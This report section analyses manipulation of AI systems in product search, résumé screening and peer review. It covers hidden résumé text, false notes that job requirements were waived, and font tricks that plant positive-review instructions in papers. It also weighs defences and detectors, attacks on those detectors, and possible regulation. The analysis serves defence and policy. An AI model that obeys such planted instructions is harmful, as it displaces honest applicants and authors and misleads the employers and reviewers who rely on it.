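Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting a page so that AI answers cite or recommend it. Much of it is harmless, such as making a product description easier to understand. Jin and colleagues say even CORE is partly meant to help small businesses, whose products language models tend to overlook when they appear late in the search results. But the same method also writes text for sellers in the voice of an invented customer.

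Yu and colleagues tested nine GEO techniques on Amazon listings. Before seeing the results, they classed four as legitimate changes of style, such as simpler language, and five as manipulation: an authoritative tone, keyword stuffing, and added quotations, sources or statistics. None made much difference. The rewritten product reached the top three in 7% to 9% of cases, compared with 7.1% before. GEO may still help in other ways, because it usually aims for a more prominent place within a written answer, not a higher rank in a list.

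Their classification is sensible for that experiment, in which a language model had to invent the quotations and statistics, but it would be too strict elsewhere. A manufacturer who adds a correct battery life to a product page gives the buyer useful information, yet the sentence would look the same if the figure were false. The boundary therefore depends partly on whether the claim is true, which neither the text's style nor its effect on the ranking can establish.

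People can't reliably tell manipulated text from ordinary text by reading it. Jin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether product texts had been manipulated. The judges flagged 98.5% of the texts with meaningless strings and 62% of those with step-by-step arguments, but only 18% of those with invented reviews. They also flagged 12% of the ordinary texts, and with so few judges, the gap between 18% and 12% may be due to chance.

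An invented review doesn't quite fit the definition of an adversarial input, because it would probably mislead the shopper too. It is ordinary consumer deception, except that the shopper may see only the resulting recommendation, not the review.

Yu and colleagues propose a defence that checks listings for signs of persuasion, whether or not their claims are true. A language model scores each listing on five devices, including appeals to authority, attacks on named competitors, and stories that lead the reader step by step to a verdict. The system moves suspicious listings to the bottom and records the reason so sellers can appeal. It caught 90% of CORE's arguments and 96% of its reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At that error rate, a shop with a million honest listings would wrongly demote about 12,000 of them.

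The defence did worse on web pages, where it caught 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews, perhaps because an argument for an informative page sounds less like a sales pitch. It missed almost every text that claimed a product suited every user and purpose, and it missed 97% of listings with made-up statistics. Yu and colleagues did not test it fully against an adaptive attacker. TopCited.ai, a company listed among their affiliations, already uses the defence, so they also have a commercial connection to it.

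### Google's rule and the reader it leaves out

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies to name "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as well as attempts to push a page up the rankings. Google said the change only clarified its existing practice. If so, the practice already covered AI answers in February, when Germain's article appeared in them within a day. The new wording may deter some businesses that had thought AI answers were exempt, but it doesn't make manipulation easier to detect.

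Several older parts of the policies prohibit white text on a white background, pages with different content for search engines and visitors, and large numbers of unoriginal pages made to influence rankings. They allow text that only screen readers can access if it is meant to help the people who use them. Hidden orders to a language model would clearly break these rules. But the list of recommended hotels that worked best for Caville and colleagues is visible to everyone and looks like any other travel article. To act against it, Google would have to show that the list is deceptive or meant to manipulate, and the new definition includes no way to distinguish manipulation from an ordinary wish to be recommended.

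The penalty falls on the website. Google may rank it lower or remove it from the results, automatically or after a person has reviewed it. That matters to a business that depends on search traffic, but someone with a disposable website loses little. The penalty can also depend on where the user is. When a well-known site hosts someone else's page mainly to help it rank well, Google may penalise the page in results outside the European Economic Area. Within the area, it may only treat the page as separate from the rest of the site.

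The rule also covers only Google Search, not answers from ChatGPT or recommendations in an online shop, so a page that Google removes may still influence other systems. The same policies prohibit automated queries without Google's express permission, including those that only check rankings. A researcher who wants to repeat Germain's test on thousands of questions therefore needs Google's consent or has to use simulations.

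The rule's main limitation is that it does nothing for people who have already read a false answer. When Google penalises part of a site for hosting another company's page, it notifies the site's owner, who can ask for a review. The policies don't provide for a notice or correction to people who saw the answer. A traveller who booked a hotel because of a planted recommendation would not be told if Google removed the page a week later. A company's spam policy also can't settle the legal questions of whether the EU's Digital Services Act requires more of large search engines and who is liable for a false answer.

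## How often do people try to manipulate AI used in hiring and peer review, and does it work?

The harm from manipulation depends on how well it works as well as how common it is. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the employer will interview ten of them, and ten applicants (1%) have hidden text in their résumés to impress the screening software. Those ten could take every interview if the trick always works, but nobody loses anything if it never does. Researchers have mostly studied prevalence and effect separately, using different data and different kinds of manipulation.

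### Hidden text in real résumés

The best evidence on prevalence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of 196,682 real résumés. The recruiting software company hireEZ supplied the résumés, with names and contact details removed. One dataset holds 83,277 résumés from the company's candidate-matching product, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other holds 113,405 résumés from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications, and goes back to July 2019. hireEZ employs one of the authors and has built the study's detectors into its own systems, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

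The researchers built two detectors. The rule-based one looks for text smaller than 4 points, text in nearly the same colour as its background, and text that leaves almost no mark on the page. A language model then reads only those passages and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. The image-based detector gives a model pictures of the pages and the text extracted from the file, and has it look for text that is missing from the pictures. This detector costs 134 times as much per résumé, and it sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

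The researchers compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

They estimate from these checks that 86% of the résumés flagged by the rule-based detector contain deliberately hidden text. Most of the false positives were harmless, such as decorative lettering or watermark fragments left by a file converter. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would turn away about one honest person for every six manipulators.

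Zhang and colleagues ran the cheaper, rule-based detector on the full collection. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, with a rate of 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems. The count includes false positives, and without them the figure would be about 0.9%, so the paper is only partly right to call it a conservative lower bound. The detector also misses an unknown amount of hidden text. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found none, but the rate among the rest could still be as high as about 3%. So 1% is a reasonable estimate of what this detector can find at one company, and the true rate could be well above it.

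### A peak in 2024

In the study's tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. These results contradict the abstract's claim that prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years".

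The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching product kept growing because the company received more résumés overall. The paper's introduction reports this correctly but describes the recent decline in the share as slight, although the share nearly halved in the tracking systems. The researchers could not estimate the number of manipulated résumés in those systems because they don't know how many résumés the systems receive.

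Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm either. Some applicants may also have found ways to hide text from the detector.

### Mostly an old trick

Between 90% and 96% of the flagged résumés contained hidden data but no instructions to a model. The hidden data was most often a list of skills, but some résumés hid invented work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before employers commonly screened résumés with language models, probably to match keyword searches. Instructions to a model appeared in about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or one in 1,400. They made up a larger share of the hidden text in the matching product, where the data are more recent, so they may be becoming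 more common.

Real applicants also use simpler methods than researchers do. Zhang and colleagues found none of the machine-tuned strings of meaningless characters common in laboratory attacks.

Many security products that employers might buy look for instructions, so they can miss a hidden list of programming languages, which looks normal to software that reads only the extracted text. The researchers tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found 7 of the 100, another found 5, and the third found 87 but also flagged nearly every résumé without hidden text.

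The study also found somewhat higher rates among applicants with master's degrees than among those with bachelor's degrees. Rates were lowest among applicants with doctorates, but those figures are based on seven flagged résumés in one dataset and five in the other. Most of these differences are small compared with the overall rate of about 1%, and the researchers warn employers not to judge applicants by them.

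### What one added sentence does to a ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by writing ten synthetic résumés and having two models rank them for an IT support job. They then gave one résumé an extra, visible sentence that either claimed the candidate was exceptionally good or ordered the model to rank the candidate first. The sentence contained no new qualifications. They ran each test 100 times, with the résumés in random order.

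They measured the effect as rank gain, which is a candidate's place without the added sentence minus the place with it. A candidate who moves from seventh to third has a rank gain of 4, and one who slips from second to fifth has a rank gain of −3. The average gains were as follows:

| Who added the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, claim | DeepSeek-V3.2, order | GPT-4o mini, claim | GPT-4o mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
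| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed group | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates have an average place of 5.5, so a manipulator can gain at most 4.5 places on average, by always coming first. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both sentences produced gains close to that maximum. But the résumés followed one template and listed the same amount of experience, so the model had little else to distinguish the candidates, and almost any difference might have broken the tie.

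In the mixed group, a harder test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only the five years that the job required. Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation "occasionally" lifts a weaker candidate above a stronger one, but this understates one of their results. When a weaker candidate's résumé contained the order, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by 6.5 places on average. Five of the ten candidates can't have an average place worse than eighth, so if the figure covers all five weaker candidates, as it appears to, their average place with the order was 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice their experience.

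The claim was less reliable than the order. On DeepSeek-V3.2, it helped weaker candidates in 41% of rounds, but in those rounds they rose by more than seven places on average. The claim had little effect on GPT-4o mini.

### Who loses an interview

Rank gain doesn't show whether anyone's prospects changed. If an employer interviews the top five candidates, a strong candidate who cheats their way from third to first gains two places but would have got an interview anyway. A weaker candidate who cheats their way from sixth to fifth gains only one place, but takes an interview from someone better qualified. The greatest unfairness comes from weaker candidates who would otherwise fall just below the cut-off, and a small average gain can hide it. Baxi and colleagues did not simulate shortlists, so their results don't show how many interviews would go to different candidates.

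They did test what happens when several applicants manipulate their résumés at once. Among equal candidates, the gains shrank as more people joined in, and were close to zero once about 80% had done so. That may sound as if the problem solves itself, but much of the decline is simple arithmetic. Ten candidates share ten places, so one person's gain is always someone else's loss. If *k* of the ten add a sentence and always take the top *k* places, their average gain is

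5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

If only one of ten competitors manipulates the model, that competitor gains an average of 4.5 places in the ranking. The average gain for each manipulator falls to 1 place when eight do it and to zero when all ten do, even though the model is completely fooled every time.

Honest candidates fall further as more of the others manipulate, which gives them more reason to do the same. In the same example, one manipulator pushes each of the nine others down half a place on average. Eight manipulators push the remaining two down to ninth and tenth, an average drop of four places. Manipulation in real hiring, at a prevalence of about 1%, is still at the stage where a successful manipulator gains the most.

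### From a higher rank to a job

Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' prevalence by Baxi and colleagues' effect would be a mistake, because most real manipulators hide lists of skills, while Baxi and colleagues tested praise and orders. A false list of skills might work better than praise because it gives the model apparent evidence that the candidate meets the requirements. It could also work on older keyword software. Neither study measured these effects.

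The results are also hard to apply to newer systems. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the experiment covered one job and one screening prompt. Real applicants could also use subtler manipulation. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, includes résumés with a false note that the employer has waived a requirement. Others include a request to accept related experience for now and leave any gaps for a later check, which sounds like something a recruiter might want.

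Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Baxi and colleagues followed a manipulated application through to a real hiring decision. The hireEZ data don't record who got an interview or a job, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working systems because they might have harmed real applicants. A recruiter may discover in an interview that a candidate invented their skills, which protects the employer from a bad hire but doesn't help an honest applicant who has already missed the shortlist.

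The two studies don't cover credit, insurance or public benefits either. Their results may not apply there, because those decisions often depend on figures such as income, which an institution can check against other records. The same weakness could still matter where a model reads a free-text explanation or an uploaded letter.

### Orders hidden in research papers

Academic peer review gives a closer look at real decisions. Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, other researchers assess it, and some now paste it into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's response as their review. An author who expects this can hide a message to the chatbot in the file.

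In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public repository. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, including the minor, easily fixed weaknesses it should mention. Many authors had probably copied their instructions, since much of the wording was identical from paper to paper.

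These 18 papers don't show how common the practice is, because Lin searched for known phrases in public versions, and authors could have deleted the hidden text before posting their papers. Conference organisers can count cases much more reliably because they have the files that reviewers received. For this reason, a blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, urged two of the largest machine-learning conferences to search their submissions. A preliminary check by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025 found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, but ICML gave no exact number.

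Some authors defended hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes an author who began hiding text in response to AI-written reviews, and its writer had heard of no consequences for the reviewers. Lin points out that a real trap would make the chatbot write something harmless and recognisable. The text in these papers consistently asked for favourable treatment instead.

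ICML also rejected the excuse, comparing the practice to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. It still let the accepted papers stand in 2025, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets much harsher rules for 2026, making prompt injection grounds for rejecting every paper by the same author, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

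### Do hidden orders change reviews?

Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which manipulated text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own informal test, however, hidden text made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments. The effect therefore depends partly on what the reviewer asks for, which the paper's author can't control.

Newer models still respond to hidden instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to two leading conferences. They altered a font so that a human saw a line such as a copyright notice while software extracted an instruction to write a positive review. They report that the effect varied sharply between model families and that simple instructions raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance-level scores. An author who hides an instruction doesn't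 know which model a reviewer will use, so the average effect in practice depends on reviewers' habits as well as on the models.

Authors can also raise their scores without hidden prompts. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that visible changes to presentation, such as a rewritten abstract or a more impressive list of contributions, can sway AI reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that having a language model rewrite a paper once, without tuning against the reviewer, raised its scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an average rise of 0.45 points from rewriting that left the scientific content unchanged.

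Rewriting an abstract to win a higher score from an AI reviewer is much harder to police than hiding text in a paper. *PhantomLint* (2025), a detector for hidden instructions, found at least part of the concealed text in every real document known to contain some. A rewritten abstract has no hidden text to detect, and conferences allow authors to improve their writing. If AI reviewers reward polish more than they should, the only real remedy is to change how they judge papers or how much their scores count.

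### When organisers hide the text

Hidden text can also catch reviewers who break the rules. For its 2026 conference, ICML banned language models for some reviewers, all of whom had said they would accept the ban. The organisers then put invisible instructions in every submitted paper, telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

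ICML caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. Someone checked every flagged review by hand, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation across the whole exercise at one in 10,000.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that understates how often reviewers broke the ban, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI. The trap also missed anyone who noticed the text, reworded the chatbot's answer or used a model that ignored the instruction. The trap was public knowledge for most of the review period, and the organisers think it may have caught only the most careless cases.

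The exercise also provides some of the clearest evidence that hidden text can influence a working review process. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Authors might not obtain good reviews at the same rate, because a model may include two harmless phrases but still refuse to praise a weak paper. Still, hundreds of reviewers submitted text that a hidden instruction had shaped, either because they didn't notice or because they didn't care.

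The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used a similar trap in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from reviewers who felt the organisers were treating them as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews.

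The trap can also hurt authors who have done nothing wrong. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing eight papers for NeurIPS, saw some of the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents. He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. The organisers say they tell reviewers who contact them not to penalise the papers, but Auer thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without finding out.

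## If the weakness cannot be removed, what can a rule demand?

No known defence stops every manipulated post, web page or résumé, so nobody could comply with a rule that required complete protection. The available defences stop some attacks, but most also cause errors that harm honest people. A workable rule has to account for both the attacks these defences stop and the errors they cause.

### What the main defences do and cost

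In adversarial training, a developer runs known attacks against a classifier, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains the classifier. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that this protects mostly against the kinds of attack the developer knew about. They ran four attack programs against classifiers that detect rumours in tweets. The most successful fooled an ordinary BERT classifier 75% of the time, and 63% of the time after adversarial training. Retraining can also make a classifier worse at classifying ordinary text, as happened with the Wikipedia comments.

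Chai and colleagues propose a different approach. A language model rewrites each post several times, the classifier scores the original and all the rewrites, and the system averages the scores. A misspelling or an odd synonym that fools the classifier is unlikely to survive every rewrite. Suppose that the scores vary around an average that is on the correct side of the threshold, at a distance *δ* from it. If their variance is *σ*² and there are *N* rewrites, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

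*σ*² / ((*N* + 1)*δ*²).

With *σ* and *δ* both at 0.2, the formula guarantees nothing for a single text, but with nine rewrites the chance of error is at most 10%. The formula assumes the errors are independent. If the classifier misses a polite insult because the insult contains no rude words, it will probably miss the rewrites too, and averaging won't help.

In the rumour test, this method cut the worst attack success rate to 32% with one classifier and to 20% with five. All four attacks were existing programs, so an attack designed against the rewriting step might succeed more often. The method is also expensive, because with nine rewrites and five classifiers, a platform has to use a language model to generate nine new versions of every post and then calculate 50 scores.

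Input cleaning is cheaper. Software corrects misspellings, replaces lookalike characters and removes text that people can't see. According to Chai and colleagues, such methods work well against altered characters but poorly against common synonyms and rewritten sentences. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends deleting invisible text from résumés, converting the files to plain text and keeping both versions for later checks. The deletion has to come first, because in plain text a hidden word looks like any other. Cleaning doesn't remove false claims in the visible text.

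Attack detectors leave the text as it is and alert a human moderator. Attack programs often rely on rare words, so one detector checks text by swapping rare words for common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label drops by more than 0.05.

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed that attackers can target the detectors. The RedHerring program adds words to a text that trigger the detector but leave the classifier's label correct. A moderator who investigates finds nothing to fix, and after enough wasted checks may start to ignore the alarms. On news articles and film reviews, the program lowered the accuracy of three detectors by an average of 39, 62 and 39 percentage points. The majority vote of three annotators agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts but only 41% of texts altered by RedHerring.

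Rusert counts each of these alarms as a mistake, although someone had tampered with the text. Either way, the alarm wastes the moderator's time. A bigger limitation is that RedHerring needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, and ordinary platform users rarely see those scores.

As a partial fix, Rusert suggests ignoring the alarm when the classifier is at least about 90% confident. On news articles, this raised one detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 35% to 83%, but lowered its detection of ordinary attacks from 97% to 89%. An attacker who knew about the fix could look for a change that makes the classifier confidently wrong, and the system would then suppress the alarm.

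The remaining approach is to separate instructions from data, for example by marking a résumé as outside material. David C, who doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary software to limit what they can do. A model that reads a stranger's email should have no more access than the stranger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a similar Microsoft system that controls how information flows through an AI agent.

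Such limits can stop an email assistant from leaking files, but they don't protect résumé screening, where the model's only output is the score the attacker wants to change.

### A defence that rejects honest applicants

Mu and colleagues measured how defences affect attackers and honest applicants. They had language models compare real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and class each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if hidden text moved the candidate into a higher class.

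The most effective text was usually a false note that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. It succeeded in 33% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model. Hidden keywords, which resemble the skill lists common in real résumés, succeeded in only 7% to 23% of cases on ten of the twelve model set-ups. Every kind of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the other two, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to minimal. The rates for GPT-5 mini were between 9% and 38% with reasoning set to high, so the settings can matter as much as the choice of model.

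The researchers then tested two defences. The first was one extra sentence in the instructions, telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The second was extra training on 10,000 general examples, many of them unrelated to hiring, in which the researchers had planted a stray instruction for the model to report. The table averages the results over the four kinds of hidden text:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Honest candidates accepted |
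|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Extra sentence | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The extra sentence reduced successful attacks by 10.1 percentage points and increased false rejections by 12.5 points, though the paper's abstract writes both figures as percentages. In relative terms, it stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks and caused the model to reject about 27% of the honest candidates it had previously accepted. Extra training did better on both counts, reducing successful attacks by 15.4 points and increasing false rejections by 10.4 points. The two defences together reduced successful attacks by 26.3 points and increased false rejections by 19.4 points.

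Some of the newly rejected candidates may have been poor matches anyway. Three people with hiring experience judged whether the candidate was a match in 61 of the pairs, and all three agreed on only 25. Still, a warning about cheating shouldn't change the verdict on a résumé that contains none. The results in the table appear to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, and the warning worked much better on some others. On GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, it cut attack success from about 95% to 32%.

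Each defence was also weak against one type of attack. The extra sentence made almost no difference to the false notes about requirements, which still worked 81% of the time. Extra training helped least against hidden keywords, presumably because they contain no instruction for the model to detect.

### When cheating is rare, small error rates matter

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, 100 of which contain hidden text. A detector catches 95% of the manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of the honest applicants. It flags 95 manipulators and 99 honest applicants, so about half of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

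The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. If *p* is the share of applicants who cheat, *d* the share of cheats the detector catches and *q* the share of honest applicants it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged applicants who cheated is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If 10% of the applicants cheated, 91% of those flagged would be guilty. If only 1% cheated, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of those flagged to be guilty. That is hard but not impossible. The 86% confirmation rate of hireEZ's rule-based detector implies that it wrongly flags about 0.15% of résumés.

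By the same arithmetic, Mu and colleagues' extra sentence seems to do more harm than good. If their rates applied to these 10,000 applications, the sentence would stop about ten manipulators and cause about 1,240 honest applicants to lose their acceptance. The comparison is rough, but even if only a tenth as many honest applicants were harmed, they would still far outnumber the manipulators stopped.

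The harm to honest applicants also depends on what the employer does with a flag. If it rejects all 194 flagged applicants, 99 honest people lose their chance. If it instead rescores each flagged résumé using only the text a human would see, manipulators lose their advantage and honest applicants lose little or nothing.

### What newer models can resist

Developers report that their models resist hidden orders much better in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a test that gives an attacker 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it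 includes. OpenAI's October figure, reported in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), means that about one in 35 attacks hidden in outside content got through.

Other models remain very weak. The security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker of such tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's rates of success within 15 attacks range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A software company can build a screening tool on any of these models, so the best results are a poor guide to the product an employer buys.

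These tests mainly measure whether planted instructions can take over a model, not whether ordinary false claims can mislead it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 5.9% of cases in the 15-attempt test, but Caville and colleagues, who used plain claims as well as instructions, steered it in 26% of trials within 20 attempts. Published defences have also tended to fail once attackers adapted to them.

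### A maximum attack success rate

A regulator could ban the sale of any screening tool that fails against more than, say, 5% of attacks. Providers would know what they had to achieve, and buyers could compare products. Given the gap between 2.3% and 94.3%, even a crude limit would exclude the weakest systems.

The same model can pass one test and fail another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with no added safeguards, the first attack worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards can also make a large difference. VentureBeat gives the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in a web browser as 31.5% without them and 0.5% with them. OpenAI published a robustness score for GPT-5.5 that covered only known attacks through connected services, so a regulator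 could not compare it with the Claude figures.

The risk from a given success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A job applicant may get only one, but someone who edits a web page can keep trying. PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.63. In practice the risk tends to rise more slowly, since attempts similar to one that failed will often fail too.

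A provider can also train its model on a published test's attacks until the model passes. Adversarial training protects mainly against familiar attacks, so the score may improve much more than the real protection does. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models already score so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much. The company has since trained another model to search for new attacks.

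A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret, replacing them often and having independent testers examine the finished product. It could publish retired attacks so that a provider could challenge a failed result. Independence may be hard to secure, because few organisations have the expertise. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but it developed 12 of its tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose model it also ranks.

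Any limit would have to cover false rejections as well, because a screening tool that rejects every applicant has an attack success rate of zero. Numerical limits on both rates could keep the worst products off the market, but a pass would not prove that a product is safe.

### A duty to test

A rule could instead require a testing process without setting a passing score. The provider would have testers attack its system and adapt to its defences, count the errors that harm honest people, and repeat the process after every significant change.

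This approach suits language models because test results for one system don't carry over to another. Mu and colleagues gave three models the same 463 pairs of candidates and jobs, with no attack involved, and all three gave the same verdict on only 21% of the pairs. One model accepted 80% of the candidates and another accepted 20%. An employer that switches models therefore needs new tests.

Critics can fairly object that a company could complete every step, file the report and still sell a system that fails. The process may also favour large companies, since a small employer can't afford to hire people to attack its software.

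Both problems can be partly managed. Providers could do most of the testing once for each product, while employers check only their own settings and a sample of their documents. The rule could require providers to disclose the error rates they found and name the person who accepted the remaining risk, and a regulator could repeat some of the tests. But a provider might still measure a 30% attack success rate, record it accurately and release the product anyway. A testing duty therefore needs a limit beyond which the provider can't release the product. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

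### A limit on what the model may decide alone

Under this kind of rule, a model could rank applications but not reject anyone, or hide a post for review but not close the user's account. The rule still works against attacks nobody has discovered yet. David C applies the same principle to a model's access to files and tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice about AI agents in August 2026, calling for limited access and active human oversight, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

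Human review takes a lot of time, though, and can easily become a formality. At three minutes each, 10,000 applications take 500 hours to read. If a recruiter reads only the top 50, the model has in practice rejected the other 9,950, even if the employer's policy says that a human makes every decision. Reviewers also disagree, as Mu and colleagues found, and an attack like RedHerring can fill their day with false alarms.

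These costs are a reason to choose carefully what people review. Checking the 194 flagged applications from the earlier example would take less than ten hours. Checking a random sample of 200 low-ranked applications would take another ten, and would let the employer estimate how many good candidates the model misses. Reviewers will still make mistakes, but if they see the résumé as the applicant laid it out, white text on a white page will be invisible to them and can't influence their decision. They should also judge the résumé before they see the model's score, or they may simply agree with the model.

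A large platform can't have people read every post, so a limit there would have to focus on the most damaging decisions. Closing an account is harder to undo than hiding a comment for an hour, and it happens less often.

### A duty to repair harm quickly

Since some attacks will succeed whatever the defences, a rule could require organisations to correct wrong decisions within a set time. A platform would restore a harmless post, and an employer would reconsider an applicant it had wrongly rejected. People wrongly flagged by a detector can help identify these errors, because the 99 honest applicants in the example know that they hid nothing. The expense of correcting errors also gives organisations a reason to prevent them.

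But the people a manipulator displaces usually don't know it happened. An honest applicant pushed into eleventh place when there are ten interviews gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, so an appeals process doesn't help them. By the time anyone discovers the manipulation, the employer may have filled the job. Manipulators can also appeal, and may claim that a file converter added the hidden text.

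The rule would therefore have to make the organisation look for the victims. If an employer keeps the original files, the text its software extracted and the model's scores, it can remove the hidden text, rank the applicants again and find out who should have had an interview. David C recommends logging a model's full inputs and outputs to detect attacks, and an organisation could use the same records to find the victims.

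The deadline would have to depend on the harm. Restoring a post about an election the day after the vote repairs very little, while an employer can correct a shortlist until it makes an offer. After that, an apology or compensation may be the only remedy, which is a good reason to have a person check the shortlist before the offer. Keeping thousands of résumés in case a shortlist needs correcting also creates a privacy risk, so the rule would need to set a date by which the employer deletes them.

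## What does the law require of AI that helps decide about jobs, credit or benefits?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) directly addresses adversarial inputs to systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. It combines a general standard of security with duties to manage risk, test the system and keep a person in charge, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027, so they don't bind anyone yet. Until then, European employers and lenders mainly have to follow data protection and discrimination law. The main American rules cover discrimination, notice and explanation, and hardly address manipulation.

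### Which text systems are high-risk

Outside regulated products such as medical devices, the Act classes a system as high-risk based on its intended use, not its technology. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, so a small classifier and a large language model that score the same job applications fall into the same category. Annex III and Article 27 together determine which deployers must assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

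| Use of the system | High-risk under Annex III? | Must the deployer assess the effect on rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Yes | Only public bodies and private providers of public services |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits | Yes | Yes |
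| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit category excludes it | No |
| Moderating posts or ranking search results | Not listed | No |

Oddly, a retailer can screen 10,000 job applicants without this assessment, while a small bank has to complete one before it scores any borrowers. The retailer may still have to complete a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers some of the same issues.

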